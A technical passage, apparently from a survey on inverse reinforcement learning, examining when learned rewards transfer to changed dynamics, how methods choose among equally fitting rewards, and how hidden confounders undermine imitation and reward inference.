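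Suppose a learner has watched a noisy agent in the original building and learned the shaped reward with $\Phi(0)=0$ and $\Phi(1)=10$, stored as a table $r(s,a)$. This is an easy mistake to make, because an analyst who fixes the reward for *stay* at zero in both rooms, as economists do with an outside option, gets this table. The table gives 9 for pressing *switch* in room 0, so in the half-rewired building, as in the fully rewired one, the agent presses that button forever without moving. Its return under the learned reward is $9/(1-0.9)=90$, but its true return is 0 instead of 9. Even an agent that starts in room 1 leaves, because under the learned reward it loses 9 once and then gains $0.9\times 90=81$. Its true return is 1 instead of 10.

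This is consistent with the theorem that shaping is harmless under any transition law, because the stored table still contains the shaping terms for the old building's transitions.

| Action | Shaped reward stored in the original building | Shaping recomputed in the half-rewired building |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay in room 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Switch in room 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Stay in room 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch in room 1 | −9 | −9 |

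With the recomputed values, the agent goes to room 1 and remains there, as the theorem promises for an unchanged discount factor. In general, if the transition law changes from $P$ to $P'$, the stored reward differs from a correctly shaped one by

$$\gamma\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{P}[\Phi(S')\mid s,a]-\mathbb{E}_{P'}[\Phi(S')\mid s,a]\big).$$

This error is 9 for *switch* in room 0 and −9 for *stay*. It grows with the potential, so a little shaping does no harm. In the half-rewired building, the best actions stay the same as long as $\Phi(1)-\Phi(0)$ is between about −1.1 and 0.9. Turning the room reward into its own advantage function takes a difference of 1, which is outside this range. An agent with the advantage function as its reward keeps pressing *switch* in room 0, because that was the correct button in the old building.

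### Rewards that depend on the outcome

Storing the reward as $R(s,a,s')$ makes shaping safe, but it allows successor-state redistribution, which can do more damage. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any true reward, any two transition laws and any function $L(s,a)$, redistribution under the first law can produce a reward whose expected value under the second is $L(s,a)$ at every state-action pair where the two laws differ.

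The proof needs only two equations for each state and action. If $x(s')$ is the reward for ending up in $s'$, the behavior in the first environment fixes the weighted average $\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,x(s')$, and we want $\sum_{s'}P'(s'\mid s,a)\,x(s')$ to equal $L(s,a)$. Both sets of weights sum to 1, so if they differ, neither is a multiple of the other and the equations have a solution.

For example, suppose the door of room 0 opens on 50% of attempts during the demonstrations and on 51% afterwards. A reward of 5,000 when it opens and −5,000 when it jams averages zero during the demonstrations, just like the room reward, but 100 afterwards. The rewards have to be this large because the change in the door is so small. The theorem doesn't limit the size of rewards, but if none exceeds $B$ in magnitude, this change can shift the average by at most $0.02B$.

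The theorem applies to every data source computable from the Q-function, including optimal and noisy policies. Skalse and Abate conclude that such data are too ambiguous to guarantee that a learned reward will transfer to a different environment. The theorem shows that a disastrous reward fits the data, but not that a learner would choose it. Comparisons of trajectories avoid most of the problem because they can detect redistribution of reward among outcomes that occur.

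The result also depends on how one defines a reward. If rewards have the form $r(s,a)$, redistribution can't change anything, and a reward computed from the exact Q-function transfers everywhere. But a noisy policy still leaves the shaping undetermined, which is enough to cause the failure in the half-rewired building.

### What exact transfer requires

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that receive a steep bonus for randomness. They show that the data must determine the reward $r(s,a)$ up to a constant if every reward that fits the data is to produce the same behavior under all transition laws close to the original one. This holds however small a change in the dynamics we allow, because even the smallest neighborhood contains two transition laws such that rewards differing by more than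 a constant produce different behavior under at least one of them. Their later work states the condition for any full-dimensional set of transition laws, meaning one in which the probabilities can vary a little in every direction. Demonstrations from a single environment never meet this condition when there is more than one state and the reward is unrestricted.

Transferring a learned reward to one known environment requires less than transferring it to arbitrary environments. The rewards that fit the demonstrations can differ, as long as they all give the same optimal policy in the new environment. Rolland and colleagues give a condition for this when the learner has observed two experts.

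New constraints can make a learned reward fail, just as new dynamics can. In an example from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, an agent with $\lambda=1$ chooses between two actions with rewards 0 and 2, but may take the better one at most 75% of the time. Without the limit it would take that action 88% of the time, so with the limit it takes it exactly 75% of the time. An observer who ignores the limit infers a difference in reward of $\log 3 \approx 1.1$, and wrongly predicts that lifting the limit will change nothing. An observer who knows about the limit learns only that the difference is at least 1.1. Active constraints therefore add to the ambiguity that shaping already causes.

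### Nearly exact transfer

We cannot expect a reward learned from finite data to transfer exactly. In their 2024 paper on transferability, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call a learned reward $\varepsilon$-transferable to a set of transition laws if, under each law, the agent that optimizes it comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable total, which is the true return plus the bonus for randomness.

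They show that the rank condition for two experts doesn't guarantee this. Their example uses two rooms, the room reward, a discount factor of 0.9 and $\lambda=1$. In the first environment, the agent's next room is room 0 with probability 0.75, whatever it does. In the second, this probability is 0.25, except that one action in room 0 raises it slightly, say to 0.26. The first expert's actions make no difference, so it chooses at random. The second expert takes the special action 49.8% of the time, and an expert with the opposite goal would take it 50.2% of the time. A learner would need about 50,000 choices in room 0 to tell these two experts apart. The negated room reward therefore fits both experts almost perfectly, although the two environments satisfy the rank condition.

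Now put the agent in a third environment, where it can either stay in room 0 or move to room 1, which has no exit. With the true reward, it would stay in room 0 on 21% of its steps there. With the negated reward, it stays on 96% of them and loses about 4.81. (The paper's formula for the third environment gives the agent its choice in room 1 instead. That version would lose only about 1.1, while the one described here reproduces the published figure.)

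The trouble is that the two experts' environments leave almost the same changes undetected. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure this with principal angles between the two environments' subspaces of shaping changes. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one and any direction in the other. It is always zero here, because both subspaces contain the constant rewards. The second is the smallest angle between directions that are perpendicular to this shared one:

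$$\cos\theta_2=\max_{v,\,w}\ \langle v,w\rangle,$$

where $v$ and $w$ are directions of length 1 in the two subspaces, both perpendicular to the constant rewards. The rank condition holds exactly when $\theta_2$ is greater than zero, but the size of the angle also matters.

The table gives the angle between the original building and four others. The last two columns give the true return, starting in room 0, of an agent that follows the best plan and of one that uses the stored shaped reward.

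| New environment | $\theta_2$ | Best plan | Stored shaped reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Door of room 0 jams 1% of the time | 0.2° | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Door of room 0 jams 20% of the time | 4° | 8.8 | 4.2 |
| Half-rewired building | 56° | 9 | 0 |
| Fully rewired building | 84° | 9 | 0 |

When the door jams 20% of the time, the agent keeps leaving room 1 because the stored reward gives 9 for every attempt to return, even failed ones. Leaving becomes worthwhile under this reward once the door jams more than 11% of the time.

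A large angle is bad for a learner that has observed only the original building and good for one that can also observe an expert in the new one. The theorem for two experts states that if each expert is within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal under the learned reward, that reward is $\varepsilon$-transferable to every transition law with

$$\varepsilon=\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)},$$

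where $\eta$ and $\sigma$ are constants that depend on the problem. Each expert confines the learned reward to a strip around the rewards that fit its behavior exactly, and the true reward lies where the two strips cross. If they cross at a shallow angle, they overlap in a long, thin diamond, and the learned reward may be at its far end. In the example with the negated reward, the angle is about 0.36°. The factor $1/\sin^2(\theta_2/2)$ is then about 22,000 times larger than for the original and half-rewired buildings.

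The theorem for one expert guarantees that, in a new environment $P$, the loss is at most

$$\varepsilon_P=\frac{2}{\eta}\max\Big\{\frac{2\hat\varepsilon}{\sigma},\ D^2\sin^2\theta_{\max}\Big\}.$$

Here $\theta_{\max}$ is the largest principal angle between the old and new environments, and $D$ is the greatest distance between any two rewards the learner considers. More data can shrink only the first term. The second depends on how far the environment has changed and how extreme the candidate rewards are, which is why an angle of 4° is enough to cause failure with a potential of 10.

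These guarantees are too loose to certify a reward in practice. With the entropy bonus, a discount factor of 0.9, rewards no larger than 1 and $\lambda=1$, the bound for two experts contains the factor $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. Using Tsallis entropy as the bonus instead avoids this exponential growth but still gives large constants. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour present their conditions as sufficient for the worst case and leave open whether those conditions are necessary.

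Their experiment supports the qualitative prediction. Two experts crossed a grid in which wind could push them one square further, north for one expert and east for the other. The researchers varied the chance of a push from 1% to 100% and the number of demonstrations per expert from 1,000 to 1,000,000. They then tested the learned rewards in two new environments, one with a south wind and one with no wind but with the effects of the actions rotated. A higher chance of a push made the experts' environments differ more, which increased the second principal angle. The learned rewards were then closer to the true reward and transferred better to both test environments.

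### Estimating the reward and the new policy together

Estimation errors can make transfer fail even when an added assumption resolves the ambiguity about which reward is correct. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that has demonstrations from a source environment and ordinary records of transitions from a target environment. Fixing an anchor, such as the reward for doing nothing, selects one reward. The obvious method estimates this reward from the source, then treats the estimate as exact when planning for the target.

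Suppose the source has a single state and the learner has to solve $q=1+0.9q$, whose solution is 10, but the optimizer stops at 9.5. A two-stage method passes this error of 0.5 on to the target, even though the learner could have detected it. Substituting 9.5 into the right-hand side gives 9.55, and dividing the discrepancy of 0.05 by $1-0.9$ gives exactly the missing 0.5.

Solving the source and target equations as one problem makes this correction automatically. Let $b_1$ and $b_2$ be the discrepancies in the source and target equations. The joint method in effect replaces $b_2$ by

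$$b_2+(I-\Pi_{\mu})(I-\gamma_1P_1^{\mu})^{-1}b_1,$$

where $\gamma_1$ is the source's discount factor, $P_1^{\mu}$ gives its transitions under the anchor policy, and $I-\Pi_{\mu}$ subtracts the anchor policy's average in each state. A small error in solving the source equation then has no first-order effect on the target. Errors in the estimated transition probabilities remain, and a learner that can solve the source equation exactly gains nothing to first order. Hao and colleagues also caution that the joint method need not win on every finite dataset, because it has to solve a larger problem. Nor can it repair a wrong anchor. With the reward for *stay* fixed at zero, perfect estimates would still send the agent to room 0 in the half-rewired building.

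Both methods were tested in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and 8 combinations of treatments. The target differed from the source in how patients responded, in the discount factor and in the weight of the entropy bonus. The learner had 2,500 source episodes and 25,000 target episodes of 20 steps each. The table gives results for three values of the target's entropy weight.

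| Weight of the bonus | Squared error in state values, two-stage | Squared error in state values, joint | Regret, two-stage | Regret, joint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 83.4 | 6.7 | 0.171 | 0.168 |
| 0.2 | 72.8 | 6.3 | 0.0595 | 0.0570 |
| 0.4 | 22.6 | 2.9 | 0.0554 | 0.0546 |

The joint method predicted the value of each state far more accurately, but its policies were only 1–4% better. An error that raises the estimates for all of a patient's treatments equally does not change which treatment looks best, so the gain matters more for forecasting outcomes than for choosing a policy. Reward accuracy also predicted performance poorly. At the lowest weight, a variant that added a joint correction to the two-stage solution had more than three times the two-stage method's reward error, but its regret was 0.168, the same as the joint method's.

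### Transfer tests

The best-known early tests come from Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, who introduced a method known as AIRL. It trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's steps from those of a learning agent, and trains the agent to fool the classifier. The classifier's score for a step has the form

$$f(s,s')=g(s)+\gamma\,h(s')-h(s),$$

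so $h$ can absorb the shaping and leave $g$ as a reward that depends only on the state. When training succeeds, $f$ equals the expert's advantage. In the two rooms, the right action in room 0 then scores 0.9 more than the wrong one, so $h(1)-h(0)=1$. The right actions in both rooms have equal scores, so $g(1)-g(0)=1$ as well, which is the room reward up to a constant.

This works only if the true reward depends on the state alone, and a good fit doesn't confirm that it does. If the agent in the original building really had the move reward, the method would infer 10/9 of the room reward and mispredict the agent in the rewired building. (Fu and colleagues also state that only a state reward can lead to the same behavior under all dynamics. As stated, this overlooks shaping stored by transition, which is also safe.)

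Fu and colleagues reported that their state rewards led to optimal or near-optimal behavior after large changes in the dynamics, while methods that ignored shaping failed. Later researchers had mixed results on similar tests. In one test, researchers train a simulated four-legged "ant" to run and then disable two of its legs. *f-IRL* (2020) describes a reward from another method that transferred successfully. The disabled ant learned to crawl with a gait unlike anything in the demonstrations, so it cannot simply have copied the expert's movements. But when the same researchers ran AIRL, they could not match its published performance. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which modifies AIRL to reuse old experience, reports that its learned rewards helped agents adapt to changed dynamics.

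*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests one reason for the inconsistency. It runs AIRL with each of two standard algorithms for training the agent, PPO and SAC, in a maze and on ants with disabled or lengthened legs. In one comparison, rewards learned with PPO transferred well whichever algorithm trained the new policy, while rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly. The ambiguity is the same in both cases, so the training procedure may also cause transfer to fail.

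The most systematic recent comparison uses small simulated environments. In their experiment with 1,000 new environments, Villin and colleagues also tested methods that imitate the expert. The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100, after 100 demonstrations from the "evenly different" and "mixed" training sets.

| Method | Evenly different set | Mixed set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward from several environments, chosen actively without a warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
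| Single policy trained to imitate experts in several environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Direct copy of the expert's policy in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Reward from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Adversarial imitation (GAIL) in one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |

When learners saw the expert in only one environment, inferring a reward gave worse results than copying the expert. Rewards transferred better than policies, as is usually argued, only when learners had seen the expert in several environments. The learned rewards could depend on the action as well as the state, so a reward learned in a single environment could include shaping that hurt performance in a new one. The experiment does not show how well a reward that depends only on the state would have transferred.

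## How do learning methods choose among rewards that fit equally well?

When many rewards fit the demonstrations equally well, an algorithm that returns only one has to use information that is not in the data. Some methods allow only certain rewards, such as those that ignore the action. Others allow many rewards but rank some above the rest. A more cautious approach keeps every reward that fits and postpones the choice until someone has to make a decision.

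### Allowing fewer rewards

Economists restrict the reward by fixing the utility of an outside option. Machine-learning researchers more often require the reward to depend only on the state. In the two rooms, this requirement rules out the shaped reward, which gives 0 for staying in room 0 and 9 for leaving it. It also rules out every other shaping of the room reward except adding a constant. Shaping adds $0.9\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, and the two actions in a room lead to different rooms, so they get the same addition only if $\Phi(0)=\Phi(1)$. The behavior of a noisy agent with a known $\lambda$ therefore determines the room reward up to a constant. An optimal agent's behavior still doesn't determine the scale or rule out the constant reward.

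Restricting rewards to depend only on the state doesn't help in every environment. Suppose a building has a lobby and two offices, A and B. From the lobby the agent chooses an office, and from either office it always returns to the lobby. The agent earns 1 in office A and nothing elsewhere. With a discount factor of 0.9, adding 9 to the lobby's reward and subtracting 10 from each office's changes no decision, because an office visit always follows a lobby visit, so the two changes cancel ($9-0.9\times 10=0$). If the agent could also wait in the lobby, it would still go to office A under the original reward but would stay in the lobby under the altered one.

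Fu and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring all states to be linked. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. The lobby is not linked to the offices until the bench arrives. Cao and colleagues object that this condition does not constrain actions enough. If there is only one action and its outcome is random, all states may be linked, but the agent makes no choices that an observer could learn from. They prove that linking is necessary and sufficient if transitions are deterministic, or if each state has as many actions with linearly independent outcome probabilities as it has possible next states.

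Sometimes no state reward fits, as when the log-odds of the right action are 0.8 in room 0 and 1.0 in room 1. Cao and colleagues suggest a least-squares compromise. In this example, it makes room 1 worth 1 more than room 0, and the reward still depends slightly on the action.

*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studies a different restriction, that the reward must be the same at every time step, as in the example of an agent that acts only twice. Cao and colleagues extend the analysis to environments with chance. One condition they find necessary is that at some time step the agent could be in any of the states. The lobby building doesn't meet this condition either, because the agent can be in the lobby only on every second step.

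Another common restriction is to make the reward a weighted sum of known features. Whether this helps depends on the features. Suppose the features in the two rooms are being in room 1, with weight $w_1$, and pressing *switch*, with weight $w_2$. A noisy agent with $\beta=1$ loses 0.9 by a mistake in either room, which gives two equations:

$$0.9\,w_1+0.1\,w_2=0.9,\qquad 0.9\,w_1-1.9\,w_2=0.9.$$

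The only solution is $w_1=1$ and $w_2=0$, the room reward. If the second feature is instead pressing the button that the agent usually presses in that room, both equations become $0.9\,w_1+w_2=0.9$. Both the room reward and 0.9 times the move reward satisfy this. There are still only two weights to learn, but the features no longer rule out the move reward, which fails in the rewired building.

Fu and colleagues tested the state-only restriction in random environments with 16 states and 4 actions. AIRL recovered the true reward when the learned reward could depend only on the state, but it recovered a shaped advantage function when the reward could also depend on the action. Under new transition dynamics, a policy trained on the state-only reward was optimal, while one trained on the state-action reward was only slightly better than random.

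The results were less clear-cut for simulated robots. For the ant with two disabled legs, a policy trained on AIRL's state reward scored 130, compared with 316 for one trained on the true reward and −59 for a policy copied from the original ant. An older adversarial method scored about −44 with or without the restriction to state rewards, so the restriction doesn't help a method that already learns poorly. The restriction can also lower scores. When AIRL only had to imitate a running "half-cheetah" in the original environment, it scored 1,840 without the restriction and 892 with it. One possible reason is that such tasks usually penalize effort, which depends on the action.

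### Preferring some candidates to others

Ng and Russell chose among feasible rewards by maximizing a margin, the amount by which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives. If state rewards in the two rooms must lie between −1 and 1, maximizing the margin gives −1 for room 0 and 1 for room 1. They also subtracted a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute rewards, which favors rewards that are zero in most states. Here the penalty has no effect until its weight reaches 2, above which both rewards become zero and no longer explain the behavior. The nearest-cost rule in inverse optimization also chooses among feasible answers, but by closeness to the analyst's prior guess instead of by margin.

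A large margin makes the policy easy to reproduce, but it isn't evidence that the reward is the true one. If the reward may also depend on the action, the same rule gives a reward of 1 for staying in room 1 and −1 for everything else. In the fully rewired building, an agent with this reward moves back and forth between the rooms, because the only rewarded button now takes it out of room 1.

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, makes the preference explicit. The learner starts with a prior probability for each reward and updates it as the data $D$ arrive. For any two rewards,

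$$\frac{p(r_1\mid D)}{p(r_2\mid D)}=\frac{p(D\mid r_1)}{p(D\mid r_2)}\times\frac{p(r_1)}{p(r_2)}.$$

If the two rewards predict the same behavior, the first ratio on the right is always 1, so no amount of data changes their relative probability. Suppose the prior gives 70% to the room reward, 20% to 0.9 times the move reward and 10% to the constant reward. After the learner has watched a noisy agent with $\beta=1$ in the original building for a long time, the constant reward has almost zero probability, and the other two have 78% and 22%, still in the ratio of 7 to 2. In the fully rewired building, a learner that maximizes expected return will then go to room 1. If the prior probabilities of these two rewards were swapped, the same data would lead it to stay in room 0.

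A uniform prior may look neutral, but Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, prove that it can favor some policies over others. The two rooms illustrate this. If each of the four rewards is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, the chance that a policy is optimal is:

- 34% for moving to room 1 and remaining there, and the same for room 0;
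- 29% for switching rooms at every step;
- 3% for staying in whichever room the agent starts in.

Staying put in both rooms is rarely optimal under this prior because it requires the rooms to be almost equally valuable. The prior therefore strongly favors some behaviors over others before the learner has observed any, which its designer may not have intended.

### Preferences that nobody chose

Training a reward model also selects one of the candidates, even if nobody has stated a rule for choosing. Suppose a learner stores the four rewards of the two rooms in a table and starts them all at zero. It then fits them to a noisy agent's choices by gradient descent, taking small steps in the direction that improves the fit fastest. Shaping doesn't affect the fit, so no step goes in a shaping direction. If the learner ends with a perfect fit, it has therefore reached the candidate with the smallest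 sum of squares, which is the projected room reward from the discussion of distances. That reward is −0.47 for staying in room 0, 0.02 for leaving room 0, 0.47 for staying in room 1, and −0.02 for leaving room 1. Adding a very small penalty on squared rewards would lead to almost the same choice.

Now suppose the learner stores each reward as the sum of two numbers, one for the room and one for the combination of room and action. It can represent the same rewards as before, but changing a room's number changes both of that room's rewards, so gradient descent relies more on differences between rooms. Starting from zero again, it ends with −0.49 and −0.22 in room 0 and 0.49 and 0.22 in room 1. Both learners predict the agent's choices perfectly. In the fully rewired building, the first learner's reward keeps an agent in room 0, while the second's sends it to room 1.

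This calculation isolates the effect of architecture in a tiny example. Large networks are harder to analyze, but pretraining seems to have a similar effect. If each pretraining run makes a model more likely to learn some of the rewards that fit than others, this would explain why Eisenstein and colleagues got better results by combining reward models from separate pretraining runs.

### Estimating the whole feasible set

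A learner can at least postpone these choices by estimating the feasible set itself. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* credits Metelli and colleagues (2021) with the first explicit description of this set for problems without a deadline. In the construction of these rewards, an error in the estimated transition law affects only the shaping terms. If the learner's estimate of how often a door opens is off by 1 percentage point, and the rooms differ in value by 10, the reward it calculates is off by $0.9\times 0.01\times 10=0.09$. The estimated set is therefore close to the true one if the values are not too large.

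This works less well if the learner has only a fixed dataset. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) considers the rewards that are feasible whatever happens in the parts of the environment the data do not cover. If the data miss at least one state at every time step, this set contains only "almost-constant" rewards, which are useless for planning.

The definition of the set must also change if the expert makes mistakes. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) considers an expert whose return is known to be between $L$ and $U$ below the best possible, and includes every reward for which this is true. These bounds are meaningless until the scale of the reward is fixed, since doubling the reward doubles the shortfall.

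### Averaging over the set

To choose a policy for a new environment, Lazzati and Metelli suggest minimizing the average loss over a bounded part of the feasible set. Because a policy's return is linear in the reward, this amounts to planning with the average reward in that part, called the centroid. To avoid the bias of the uniform prior, they bound the values and advantages instead of the rewards. Every deterministic policy is then equally likely to be optimal in the original environment.

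For an optimal expert, the centroid after rescaling is 1 for the expert's action in each visited state and 0 for any other action there. This is because the values range equally far above and below zero, so the shaping averages to zero, and the losses for avoided actions all have the same average. For a maximum-causal-entropy expert that can reach every state, the centroid is $\log\pi(a\mid s)$.

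In the two rooms, the centroid for an optimal expert equals the move reward, so an agent that uses it in the fully rewired building settles in room 0. Lazzati and Metelli found the same tendency in simulations on a grid of 100 squares. The new environment reversed the effects of the arrow buttons, and agents trained on the centroid mostly pressed the buttons that the expert had pressed. That is sensible if the expert cared about the buttons, but not if it cared about where they led. The centroid's formula doesn't use the transition law, so the centroid is easy to estimate but can't account for the expert's destinations. Lazzati and Metelli also note that the prior may not be even-handed in the new environment.

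### Preparing for the worst case

The other option is the worst-case rule from the coin-flip example. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli describe an application by a set of possible decisions $x$ and a loss $\mathcal{L}(r,x)$, which is what decision $x$ would cost if $r$ were the true reward. If $\mathcal{R}$ is the feasible set, they measure the harm from ambiguity by

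$$\mathcal{I}=\min_x\max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\mathcal{L}(r,x),$$

the worst-case loss of the most cautious decision. They call this the uninformativeness of the data for the application.

The framework of Skalse and colleagues determines only whether the ambiguity could change the result, whereas this measure shows by how much. Suppose the room reward and 0.9 times the move reward are the only candidates left, and the agent starts in room 0. The uninformativeness is 0 in the original building, 0.8 in the half-rewired one and 4.5 in the fully rewired one, where the best possible return is 9. In the half-rewired building, going to room 1 is nearly optimal under both rewards, so the ambiguity matters little even though their optimal policies differ.

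Lazzati and Metelli give a similar example with one state and three actions. One candidate reward pays (1, 0, 0) and the other pays (0.9, 1, 0). Always taking the first action loses at most 0.1, and taking the second action 9% of the time reduces this slightly, to 0.09. (The paper recommends choosing equally between the two actions, but that would lose 0.5 if the first reward were true.)

Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, handles one application, estimating how much better one policy is than another. It accepts demonstrations from near-optimal experts, comparisons of trajectories and comparisons of whole policies. Each piece of feedback restricts the possible rewards, and Rob-ReL uses convex optimization to find the smallest difference $m$ and the largest difference $M$ between the two policies' returns that are consistent with all the feedback. It returns the midpoint, $(M+m)/2$,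 which is wrong by at most $(M-m)/2$. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the data and computation Rob-ReL needs grow only polynomially with the size of the problem, provided that some reward satisfies every restriction by some margin.

In a test of Rob-ReL, a simulated person called Alice valued three kinds of objects on a road at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, and preferred one driving policy to another by 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the difference could still be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL therefore estimated it as 0.2, the midpoint, with a maximum error of 0.82. A learner that picked an arbitrary reward that fit the feedback could have been wrong by 1.64. But because the range includes both positive and negative numbers, even Rob-ReL could not determine which policy Alice preferred.

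### Does a convenient prior hide the ambiguity?

The table compares several rules applied to the same behavior in the original building. The last two columns give the true return that an agent earns in the rewired buildings when it starts in room 0 and uses the selected reward. The best possible return in those buildings is 9.

| Rule | Rewards in room 0 (stay, switch) | Rewards in room 1 (stay, switch) | Half-rewired | Fully rewired |
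| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State-only reward | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Reward for *stay* fixed at zero | 0, 9 | 0, −9 | 0 | 0 |
| Largest margin, action-dependent rewards | −1, −1 | 1, −1 | 9 | 4.7 |
| Gradient descent on a table | −0.47, 0.02 | 0.47, −0.02 | 9 | 0 |
| Gradient descent with room numbers | −0.49, −0.22 | 0.49, 0.22 | 9 | 9 |
| Centroid, noisy expert | −1.24, −0.34 | −0.34, −1.24 | 0 | 0 |

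Publishing just one of these rows arguably hides the ambiguity. The reader sees a single reward with an excellent fit and can't tell that another reward with an equally good fit would have led to the opposite behavior.

The usual reply is that every method needs some prior. Even the worst-case approach needs a limit on the size of the rewards, because the feasible set is unbounded and every policy could otherwise lose an infinite amount in a new environment. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that it is unclear what bias a particular limit introduces. Worst-case planning is also hard to compute in general.

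A second environment can at least test a prior's predictions. In the half-rewired building, a noisy agent in room 0 would usually press one button under the room reward and a different one under 0.9 times the move reward, so about a dozen choices there would, on average, favor the correct reward by 100 to 1. A restriction that passes such tests on many tasks becomes more credible for the next one, although the half-cheetah shows that a restriction can suit one task and fail on another.

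The reply justifies using a prior, but it doesn't justify leaving out the alternatives. Even without a second environment, a learner can report how much its choice could lose. Rob-ReL, for example, gives an estimate of 0.2 with a possible error of 0.82.

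## What if the demonstrator knows something the learner does not?

So far, the learner has seen everything the demonstrator used to decide, except the economists' private shocks. Real datasets are rarely this complete. A doctor may notice that a patient looks pale, or a driver may hear a siren, but the dataset may record neither. Statisticians call such a variable a confounder if it influences both the demonstrator's action and the action's payoff. Confounding can exclude the true reward from the set of rewards that seem to fit, and then no rule for choosing from that set will find it.

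### Going or waiting

Suppose a hidden condition is good or bad with equal probability. Going gives a reward of 1 when the condition is good and −3 when it is bad, and waiting gives 0. An expert who can see the condition goes only when it is good and gets an average reward of 0.5.

The learner sees only that the expert goes half the time. If it assumes the expert's choices have Boltzmann noise, it infers that going and waiting are equally rewarding, so always going seems as good as any other policy. But always going yields an average reward of −1, and copying the expert's frequencies yields −0.5. A learner that can't see the condition does best by waiting.

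More demonstrations do not help, and the learner may even get the sign of the reward for going wrong. If the condition is good 60% of the time, the expert goes 60% of the time, so the learner infers that going is better by $\log(0.6/0.4)=0.41$. But always going would average −0.6. This reversal occurs whenever the condition is good between 50% and 75% of the time.

The private shocks in dynamic discrete choice cause less trouble because the researcher assumes a known distribution for them. In the original example, the condition raises or lowers the payoff for going by 2 from its average. A learner that knew this could infer that the average lies between −2 and 2. This range contains the true value of −1, but it also contains positive values, so the learner still couldn't tell whether to go.

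### When is copying safe?

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give a test that uses a causal diagram, in which arrows run from each variable to the ones it directly influences. In their main example, drones film a highway from above, and a learner tries to copy how drivers accelerate. The footage shows speeds and positions but not the tail light of the car in front, which drivers react to. In a simplified version where each variable has two values, the driver always acts correctly and earns a reward of 1, but the footage shows both actions equally often in any traffic situation. A learner that copies the recorded behavior perfectly therefore acts at random and earns 0.5.

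The problem is the path action ← tail light → reward. A path like this, which connects the action to the reward through an arrow into the action, is called a backdoor path. Zhang and colleagues prove that a learner can be sure of matching the expert in every environment consistent with the diagram if and only if some set of variables available to it blocks all backdoor paths. The learner should then take each action as often as the expert does given those variables. If the tail light influenced the driver but not the reward, copying would work even though the camera missed the light.

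Using more variables can make a learner worse at imitating the expert. In a test based on drone recordings, the learner could also see whether a car on the left was braking, which depended on both the tail light and the weather. The weather also affected the reward. Among moments when the car on the left brakes, the light and the weather are correlated, because if one doesn't explain the braking, the other probably does. The expert reacts to the light, so its actions are then correlated with the weather too, and a copy that can't see the light loses this correlation. A learner that ignored the car on the left reproduced the expert's distribution of rewards almost exactly, with a total difference in probabilities of 0.002, compared with 0.29 for a learner that used all the data.

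If no set of variables blocks the backdoor paths, the learner may still be able to match an intermediate outcome. Suppose the action affects the reward only through an observed event, and nothing hidden influences both the event and the reward. The learner then only has to make the event as common as it is in the demonstrations. If the event occurs in 70% of them, and would follow one action 90% of the time and the other 40%, the learner should choose the first action with probability $(0.7-0.4)/(0.9-0.4)=0.6$. (The published formula swaps the two actions.) Whether the learner can calculate the 90% and 40% from confounded data depends on the causal diagram. In a test with images of handwritten digits, this method came within 0.06 of the expert's distribution of rewards, compared with 0.19 for plain copying.

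### When can a learner still infer the reward?

Inverse reinforcement learning can fail in the same way. *Causal Imitation Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a driver who hears a car horn that the drone does not record. The driver responds correctly to the horn and so always receives a reward of 1. In the drone's data, both actions therefore have an average reward of 1 in every traffic situation, and a constant reward function fits perfectly. A learner that infers this function has no reason to prefer either action, and receives 0.5.

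Reward learning needs a stricter condition than copying, because the learner has to predict how well policies that the expert never used would perform. Ruan and colleagues start from the backdoor condition for sequences of actions in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022). They prove that such predictions are possible if the learner meets this condition with a set of variables from which it could not drop any. More generally, it is enough that the data would allow the learner to evaluate the policies if someone had also recorded the rewards. The learner then solves

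$$\min_{\pi}\max_{r}\ \sum_{x,z} r(x,z)\,\big[\rho(x,z)-\rho_{\pi}(x,z)\big].$$

Here $\rho(x,z)$ is how often action $x$ and observations $z$ occur together in the demonstrations, and $\rho_{\pi}$ is the same quantity for the learner's policy, corrected for confounding. The maximization finds the candidate reward that most favors the expert over the learner, and the minimization finds the policy that makes this worst-case gap smallest. If the result is zero or negative, the policy is at least as good as the expert under every candidate.

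The result can be negative if the learner knows something about the form of the reward. In another example, there is no confounder, and the driver chooses between actions 0 and 1 at random and earns 0.5. The learner knows the reward has the form $\alpha x+\beta z-\gamma xz$ with $0<\alpha<\gamma$. Under every such reward, action 1 is better when $z=0$ and action 0 is better when $z=1$. The learner follows this rule and earns 1, while a learner that copied the driver would earn 0.5.

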